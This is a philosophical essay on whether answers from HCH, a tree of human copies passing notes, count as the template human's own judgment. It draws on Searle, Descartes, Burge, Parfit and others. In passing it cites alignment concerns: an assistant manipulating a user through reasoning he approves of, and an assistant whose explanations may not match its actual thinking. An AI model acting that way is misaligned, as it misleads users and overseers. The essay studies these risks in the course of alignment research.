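Suppose the copies carry out a complete description of the template human's own brain, and the emulated person spends 20 simulated years thinking about future generations. Replacing every copy with a careful accountant would not change the conclusion, but replacing the brain description with someone else's could change it completely. So the emulated person makes the judgment, and the copies supply only labour. Since the emulated person is the template human after 20 years of reflection, this tree does deliver what its defenders promised, but it doesn't depend on the workers being copies of her.

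Searle would deny that anyone in this tree makes a judgment. He considered a program that reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined a man carrying it out by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes. He held that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Even if he is right, an accurate emulation would still predict what the template human would have concluded, which is enough for someone who wants to act on her judgment. Whether anyone in the tree lived through those 20 years matters a great deal for other reasons.

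In the second case, the copies run some other reasoner, perhaps an AI program that one of them found by searching for programs that make good predictions. As before, replacing the copies changes nothing, but here the conclusion belongs to that program. Cole also argued that one operator could run a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, and that the operator couldn't be both of the people who seemed to be answering. Likewise, the same copies could run one program that outputs the conclusion that distance weakens our duties to strangers and another that outputs the opposite conclusion. If carrying out the steps were enough to make a conclusion theirs, the copies would hold both views.

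An important limit of the test is that different people also agree when they reason correctly. Ten mathematicians who each checked whether 113,327 is prime would all say yes and understand why. Zhu's FAQ describes people who care about the truth and look for their own biases as tending toward the same conclusions in the long run, even when those conclusions are strange. Replacing one such person with another might not change the result, even though both used their judgment throughout. So if the result changes, the copies' judgment, or at least something particular to them, affected it, but an unchanged result doesn't show how much they understood.

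A deliberate mistake can help distinguish these cases. Suppose someone alters the table of instructions for addition so that a copy who reads a 0 while carrying leaves it as 0. Copies who only follow the table will return 1000 for 1011 + 1. Someone who knew she was adding would see that the answer was smaller than the number she started with, and would object. For the inquiry about strangers, the equivalent test would be to insert a bad argument and see whether the copies who receive it notice.

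The limit is less of a problem in practice on moral questions, because careful people often disagree about them and trees built from different people can be compared. Suppose a tree must decide how to divide money between the next town and a distant one. If it favours the next town when the person copied feels that distance matters, and divides the money equally when the person copied doesn't, then the copies' reactions are helping to determine the answer.

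### Approving of a procedure

Even when the test shows that the copies contributed only labour, the top copy might have chosen the procedure and approved of how it works. Her approval would meet the standard Zhu sets in his FAQ, where he tells users to expect reasoning they approve of, not reasoning like their own. That is a reasonable standard for an assistant, but meeting it doesn't by itself make the assistant's conclusion the user's own.

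Zhu recognised that an assistant might persuade its user to become a suicide bomber for ISIS while thinking only in ways the user approved of. This could happen if the user's standards left open some choices that happened to determine where the reasoning led. Zhu called this a potentially severe problem but not a fatal one. A clever human assistant could do the same, and the more rational a person is, the fewer conclusions anyone can lead her to by accident. Zhu also suggested that some people may be rational enough to end up with only correct beliefs if they think for long enough and nobody tries to mislead them. If that is true of the template human, her approval is worth much more, at least for questions that have a correct answer.

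The two floods show the difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose the top copy could use either of two procedures to divide the money. In one, copies decide without knowing which of the towns is near them. In the other, they first honour existing promises and ties, then divide what is left. She finds both sensible, but the first leads to an equal split and the second favours the next town. She would have approved of every step under either procedure, so her approval can't explain why she reached one answer and not the other. She could wait for both results and choose the one that seems right to her. The conclusion would then be more her own, but the procedures would have done little except give her two options.

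Her approval of a procedure is often enough when the answer to the question doesn't depend on her. If she uses a calculator to multiply 7,919 by 6,841 and gets 54,173,879, she is right to believe it even though she didn't do the calculation herself. But if the question is what she would conclude after long reflection, a procedure is reliable only if it returns that conclusion. An accurate emulation of her brain would do so. For most other procedures, she would need evidence that they reach the conclusion her own reflection would have reached, and finding them sensible isn't such evidence.

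Still, the top copy takes on some responsibility for what follows by choosing the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines Searle's room inside a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while he follows his instruction books. He isn't guilty, because he has no idea what the robot is doing. The top copy, however, knows what question she asked and decides whether to act on the reply. In this respect she is like a minister who adopts an expert committee's recommendation without having followed its reasoning. But if one of the flood victims asked her why the money was going elsewhere, she could only describe the procedure.

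## When copies understand the reasoning they continue

The top copy could give the flood victim a better answer if every copy had understood the work she passed on. Suppose copy 60 receives three pages about how to divide the money, with the question, a provisional conclusion in favour of an equal split, the arguments for it, and two unanswered objections. She follows the arguments, finds that one objection rests on a misreading, and removes it. She spends the afternoon on the other objection and slightly weakens the conclusion in response. If every copy works like this, a long series of copies with the template human's values will have read each claim in the final notes and had the chance to reject it.

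This is the strongest case for calling the result the template human's own judgment. People already accept that a conclusion is someone's own even after that person has forgotten how they reached it. A mathematician may return to a proof after six months and no longer remember why the fourth lemma holds, but she marked it as proved in her notes, so she uses it and finishes the proof. Someone who spent years deciding whether to leave her church might rely on a diary entry that settled a doubt she can hardly recall having.

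A copy has one advantage over the mathematician, because the copy starts out exactly like the writer of her notes, while a person can change a good deal between March and September. But the mathematician wrote her notes herself, and months of work on the proof changed how she thinks about it, even where she has forgotten the details, whereas copy 60 has only the three pages. So the comparison depends on how much of the mathematician's claim to her theorem comes from having done the earlier work herself.

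### Relying on a step without repeating it

The philosopher René Descartes worried about long arguments in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he wrote around 1628 and never published. He held that a person can know some things just by seeing that they are true, for example that a triangle has three sides. Nobody can take in a long deduction this way. The reasoner goes from link to link, and at the end she has to remember that each link joined the next. The certainty of the conclusion therefore depends on her memory, and is lost if she has overlooked a single link.

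In Rule VII, Descartes offers a remedy for someone who has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but doesn't yet see how A relates to E. Suppose A is twice B, B is three times C, C is half of D, and D is four times E. Descartes tells her to run through these relations repeatedly, until she passes from the first to the last so quickly that she leaves almost nothing to memory and seems to see all at once that A is 12 times E.

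A copy who finds all four relations in her notes can do this exercise in a minute, and she will then understand the conclusion as well as whoever wrote the notes. With 10,000 relations, she would need almost three hours to go through them once, at a second each, and she could never keep them all in mind together. She could still take the result from the notes, but Descartes thought little of knowledge acquired this way. He held that memorising other people's proofs doesn't make anyone a mathematician unless she can also solve problems herself, and that someone who has read every argument in Plato and Aristotle but can't form a sound judgment of her own has only learned some history.

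In Rule XVI, Descartes advises the reasoner to write down whatever she has to retain in concise symbols, because memory is often unreliable and refreshing it takes attention away from other thoughts. But he expected her to run through the symbols again herself, whereas in a tree they go to a copy who has never thought about them.

Tyler Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, starts from Descartes's remark about the links of a chain but sets certainty aside. He agrees that someone who relies on earlier steps can know the conclusion by proof, without help from the senses. Suppose line 30 of a proof uses line 4. The reasoner uses line 4 without first arguing that she remembers proving it, that her memory is usually right, and that line 4 is therefore probably true. Burge calls this kind of memory purely preservative memory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*,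 it keeps an earlier step available for later use, together with whatever justified that step. Burge argues that nobody could reason over time without it, and that people are entitled to rely on it even if they can't explain why.

At first Burge thought that communication works in much the same way. Perceiving someone's words lets a claim pass from one mind to another, just as memory lets it pass from one time to another. If so, notes would serve the tree as memory serves a single reasoner. He later decided that part of his original view was a large mistake, because a listener has to perceive the words, so her justification depends at least slightly on her senses. He still held that people may rely on what others tell them without first establishing that the speaker is reliable. Copy 41 may therefore be entitled to accept what copy 40 wrote.

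That doesn't make it the product of her own reasoning. Burge also argued, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a reasoner can rely on an earlier step without justifying it again only if she remembers the step as her own. Copy 41 has no memory of copy 40's steps, so on this view she must either work through them or take copy 40's word for them. The mathematician who has to look up her fourth lemma is in a similar position, which suggests that people take their own past word for things more often than they realise.

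David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith made the main objection to Burge's comparison in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997). A diagram can help someone see why Pythagoras's theorem is true, and she would still have her reason to believe the theorem if she learned that she had hallucinated the diagram. But if Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner, and Ben then gets evidence that he hallucinated the conversation, he loses his reason to believe the sign is there.

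Their test works well on notes. Suppose copy 41 learns that a faulty printer produced her notes by chance. Copy 38's example of the distant child and the button would still persuade her, because she can think it through herself, but a remark that 39 copies had looked for objections and found none would no longer be evidence. Most notes contain both kinds of material. The case for calling the reasoning her own is strong for the parts that would still persuade her after she learned about the printer, and much weaker for the rest.

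Christensen and Kornblith also deny that memory simply keeps records unchanged, since psychologists have found that a person's background beliefs affect what she takes in, retains and later retrieves. In one of their examples, Sophie and Sam both remember that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus, and both have forgotten how they learned it. Sophie's memory has lasted because it fits with what she learned in an excellent course. Sam's has lasted only because it fits with a book in which a crackpot claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb, though the book takes no position on who reached North America first. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's isn't.

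This helps the case for notes by making memory look worse. A written sentence doesn't change, while the emulated deliberator would have rebuilt her memories many times in 20 years. *Is Memory Preservation?* likewise accepts that people may reason from what they seem to remember, but disputes that memory simply preserves it. However, copies decide which sentences to keep, so a later copy may be in Sam's position, reading a true claim that survived only because it fits a bad theory that earlier copies liked.

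In a related puzzle, two people have the same present beliefs, abilities and memories. One proved a theorem 20 years ago and the other took a fellow student's word for it, but neither remembers how they came to believe it. If the difference still matters, people can't tell by introspection what kind of justification they have. Copies are often in this situation, because the sentence "distance doesn't matter" looks the same whether an earlier copy argued for it or took it from a pamphlet. If the tree keeps its full record, a copy can at least look up where the sentence came from.

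### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a much bolder claim for written records, arguing that they can be part of a person's mind. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, which is on 53rd Street. Inga wants to go too, and she remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. On their view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

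They didn't think that just any record counts. Otto rarely acts without his notebook, he can find what he needs easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past. (They were less sure that the last of these was necessary.)

Copy 41's notes are easy enough to consult, at least if she doesn't have to search through many pointers. The condition about trust is harder to meet. Otto's notebook can count as his memory because he doesn't question it, whereas the case for ownership depends on each copy being ready to reject what she reads. The more carefully she examines the notes, the less they resemble a memory, but accepting more of them automatically means the result owes less to her judgment. She also never accepted the entries in the past, because copy 40 did that.

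Clark and Chalmers saw no reason in principle why another person couldn't serve the same role as the notebook, as might happen in an unusually interdependent couple. Someone could use this to argue that all the copies together form one extended thinker. But the conclusions would then belong to that thinker, and it would still be unclear whether the top copy shares them.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that using something in thought doesn't make it part of the thinking. The ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people have agreed on what such marks mean, but Adams and Aizawa held that genuine thoughts don't get their meaning from convention. Human memory also has features that notebooks lack. For example, people who hear a list of words tend to remember the beginning and end best.

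If they are right, the notes are a tool, nobody is thinking about the flood between one copy's evening and the next copy's morning, and no single mind includes the notes. This is a weaker objection to the claim that the conclusion is the template human's. The mathematician's theorem is hers because she can pick up the proof, follow it and go on, whether or not her notebook is part of her mind.

### Copies who share a past but not a yesterday

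In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished direct psychological connections from overlapping chains of them. Someone has a direct connection with her past when she remembers an experience, carries out an earlier intention or still holds an old belief. These connections fade. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of a day when she was 20, but she may remember a good deal about being 60, just as at 60 she remembered being 40, and at 40 she remembered being 20. Parfit called such a chain continuity if its links were strong, meaning that each day was joined to the next by at least half as many direct connections as nearly every actual person has.

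The emulated deliberator would have a chain like this, since on the last day of her 20 years she would remember the day before, on which she had remembered the day before that, and so on back to the start. The copies don't form such a chain because they don't remember one another's days. Each is connected directly to the template human, and copies 40 and 41 are alike only because they come from the same original.

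Parfit described how some sleeping pills leave a person awake for a while but prevent her from remembering that time afterwards. A copy's whole working life is like that time. Whoever wakes up in the morning continues from the point where the pill took effect, not from the last thoughts of the evening.

Notes can also carry a few connections between copies. Copy 40 might plan to test her principle on the country protecting its coast, run out of time, and leave the plan to copy 41, who carries it out. Parfit could treat this as a weak connection between the two. He thought that what matters in survival is connectedness and continuity, and that these could hold between people who are not strictly identical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge argues that when someone intends to do a thing herself, her intention isn't fulfilled if another person does it. On his view,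 copy 40's intention would remain unfulfilled, and copy 41 would only have adopted a similar plan.

Burge also objected to an idea Parfit relied on, the quasi-memory, which is just like a memory except that the remembered experience may have been someone else's. Parfit hoped to use it to explain what makes someone the same person over time without assuming the answer. Burge argued that only a creature with a mind can have quasi-memories, and that having a mind already requires being the same individual over time. Quasi-memories don't help HCH whoever is right, because the copies have no quasi-memories of each other's thinking. Reading that copy 38 felt bound to press the button doesn't make another copy seem to remember the feeling.

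The lack of a chain affects how a copy can make a conclusion her own. At 80, the woman may hold an opinion she formed at 40 and be unable to say why. It is still hers, because she has held it ever since and it has shaped many of her other beliefs. A copy has no such conclusions from the inquiry. She can make one her own only by understanding it during her day, and her successor has to start again.

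### Choosing without a remembered past

People with severe amnesia can make ordinary choices without remembering their own lives. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, a man known as K.C. could recall no specific event from his past and couldn't imagine experiences in his future. Donna Kwan, Carl Craver and colleagues (2012) gave him choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Like other people, he valued a reward less the longer he had to wait. How quickly its value fell and how consistently he chose were both within the range of healthy volunteers. But he couldn't imagine how he would use the rewards, and couldn't give a reason for choosing a larger, later one.

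Craver and colleagues (2016) then tested moral judgment. Healthy people are less willing to harm one person to save several when they vividly imagine themselves in the situation than when they consider it abstractly. People who had lost memory for personal experience through damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form it, also showed this difference. This suggests that such memory doesn't cause the difference. In the same year, though, Cornelia McCormick and colleagues found that patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain approved of harming one person to save others less often than healthy people did. These patients said they had decided by emotional instinct.

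K.C. is a single case, the groups of patients were small, and the two studies of moral judgment had conflicting results. The tasks were also short. A moral dilemma fits into a paragraph, so nobody had to continue an inquiry from notes. A copy is much less impaired than any of the patients, since she remembers the template human's whole life and everything she has done since the morning. The results make it plausible that she would apply the template human's values to whatever she reads, but they provide no evidence about whether she would come to see a predecessor's conclusion as her own.

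### The same answer, an equally good one, or her own

In an online discussion in 2021, one participant asked where people had got the idea that HCH offers the benefits of a human thinking for a long time. Ajeya Cotra, who had used the idea in writing about how to train AI systems, answered with the example of searching for a house. There might be hundreds of cities to consider, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and dozens of important features to check in each neighbourhood, such as safety and price. With enough time, Cotra would look at all of them in turn. Many clones could instead each examine one feature of one neighbourhood. Other clones would combine the reports into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and the rest would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. With 300 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 30 features, this would take 270,000 inspections, 9,000 verdicts and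 8,999 comparisons, and the comparisons would fit into 14 rounds.

The questioner replied that this assumes problems can be broken into parts, and Cotra agreed. Christiano said that the tree could be thought of as a human thinking for a long time if all went well, but that nobody knew whether it would. He added that it isn't clear what 10,000 years of human thought would mean, and that HCH is one way to make the phrase precise. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended only the weaker claim that many non-experts could together match an expert. The questioner found this more sensible, since talk of one long-lived thinker had wrongly suggested that the tree was structured like one. The questioner thought it was more like an infinite bureaucracy.

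Adam Shimi pointed out that Christiano introduced HCH as a specification of a person's enlightened judgment, so the stronger claim was there from the start. Shimi's essay *Epistemology of HCH* explains why that claim is hard to test. Nobody has observed an enlightened judgment, so nobody can compare one with the tree's answer. People can only check whether HCH fits their intuitions about enlightened judgments, for example that such judgments draw on many perspectives and don't change without new information.

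The essay contrasts HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, which is what someone would want if she had all the facts, time to consider every option and enough self-knowledge to catch her own biases. That definition doesn't explain how to find out what she would want. HCH describes a procedure for doing so, but its defenders have to argue that the procedure gives the right answer.

Shimi and Shah were partly defending different claims. Shimi was asking whether the tree returns the same answer the template human would reach after long reflection, which here means the house she would have chosen after years of visits. Shah needed only an equally good answer, which could be a different house that is just as pleasant and no more expensive. Neither claim settles whether the template human would see why the house suits her and stand by the choice.

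An answer can be the same as the one a person would have reached after long reflection, or equally good, without her understanding the reasoning behind it. If she is choosing a house, an accurate emulation of her brain might pick the one she would have chosen after years of visits and leave her baffled by the choice. She might also choose a house after an hour's thought, for reasons she fully understands, and be wrong about it. Each claim also needs different evidence. Showing that the answer is the same requires knowing where her long reflection would have ended. Showing that it is equally good requires a standard that doesn't depend on how the tree reached it, such as the price or the journey to work. Researchers can investigate whether a copy understands the reasoning and accepts it as her own by talking to her.

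A copy's reply can even be more valuable than an answer to the question. *Epistemology of HCH* adapts an argument that Joe Collman made about debate. If the template human is altruistic, a copy asked about flood money might decide that the world has more need of a cure for some cancer, and reply with that if she can. Her reply would do far more good than any opinion about the flood, and she could explain exactly why she sent it, but it wouldn't be her judgment about the flood, which the person asking wanted.

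### Asking a copy to explain and defend the conclusion

The replacement test can't show whether anyone understood the conclusion. A useful second check is whether a copy can explain and defend it in her own words. Somebody gives the notes to a copy who had no part in writing them and questions her a day later. She has to give the reasons for an equal split, answer the best objection to it, and say what would change her mind. She also has to apply the argument to a case that isn't in the notes, such as a flood that a foreign government caused by neglecting a dam. A copy who had only memorised the notes could give the reasons but would struggle to apply the argument to a new case.

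This requires more of her than approving of a procedure, because she has to deal with the reasons for this particular conclusion. Her intuitions need not have changed. She may still feel that distance matters, as copy 41 did, provided she can explain why she gives that feeling no weight.

The two checks give different results for different kinds of work:

| What the copies do | Would a different careful person change the result? | Can a copy explain and defend it? |
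|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to 1011 by following the table of instructions | No | No |
| Work out whether 113,327 is prime, knowing what that means | No | Yes |
| Decide whether distance matters from cases they have thought through | Yes, if that person reacts differently to the cases | Yes |
| Pick the more trustworthy of two faces at a glance | Probably | Often not |

The faces show that a copy can fail the check while using her own judgment. K.C. would also have failed it, although his choices between rewards were ordinary. The check is therefore best suited to conclusions that are supposed to rest on reasons, such as those about duties to strangers.

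Christiano's programme includes something similar for AI systems. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes training an assistant to explain its actions in as much detail as its overseer wants, with the overseer questioning it as a meticulous boss might question an employee about a report. Zhu admits that the explanations aren't guaranteed to match the assistant's actual thinking, but expects honesty to be the easiest way for it to earn approval, because a thorough audit would reveal inconsistencies in false explanations.

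A copy's explanation may also differ from how the tree reached its conclusion, even if she is honest. She might think of a good argument for an equal split that played no part in the tree's reasoning. She would then have reached the conclusion by a day's thought of her own. The questioner would have to compare her explanation with the record to find out whether she was continuing the tree's reasoning or replacing it.

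It would be unfair to expect more of a copy than of the emulated deliberator, who after 20 years would also have forgotten many of her reasons and have to look them up. A reasonable standard is that the copy understands the main reasons and can find and follow the details of any step that someone challenges.

A tree can meet this standard at every point even though no copy can survey the whole argument. Suppose the conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for four levels below the top. That makes 11,111 claims, including the conclusion. A reader who spent ten minutes on each would need about 231 eight-hour days to understand them all. But each copy understands her own claim and how it follows from the ten beneath it, and she could defend it if asked.

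Suppose this tree has $700,000 to divide between two floods. One hit 1,000 households of two people in the next town, and the other hit 1,000 households of five people abroad. Copies in one branch argue that every victim, meaning every person, should receive the same amount. Copies in two other branches count 1,000 victims in each place, because the local registers list households. The top copy reads that all victims should receive the same amount and that each flood has 1,000 victims, so she gives each place $350,000, which is $175 a person in the next town and $70 a person abroad. Treating all 7,000 people equally would have meant giving each person $100, with $200,000 going to the next town and $500,000 going abroad.

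Each copy could explain and defend her own claim, and the top copy's reasoning follows from what she read. The mistake comes from how distant branches use one word. Copies could look for such mistakes by comparing claims two at a time, and HCH sets no limit on how many copies can do this, but 11,111 claims make nearly 62 million pairs and about 229 billion groups of three. The copy who ordered the comparisons would still read only a report of the results, so she would be taking the other copies' word for it, as Ben took Mary's.

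Descartes allowed that people who have seen how each link of a long chain joins the next may say they have seen how the first joins the last. In the tree, different copies have seen different joins, and no copy has seen them all. The emulated deliberator would have worked through all 11,111 claims herself, so when she opened the registers she might have remembered that she had been thinking about people, though she might also have missed the mistake. If someone from abroad complained, copies could trace the mistake within a few questions. Those who had argued for equal treatment and those who had counted the households would have little to take back, but the top copy, who had never seen either definition, would have to change her mind.
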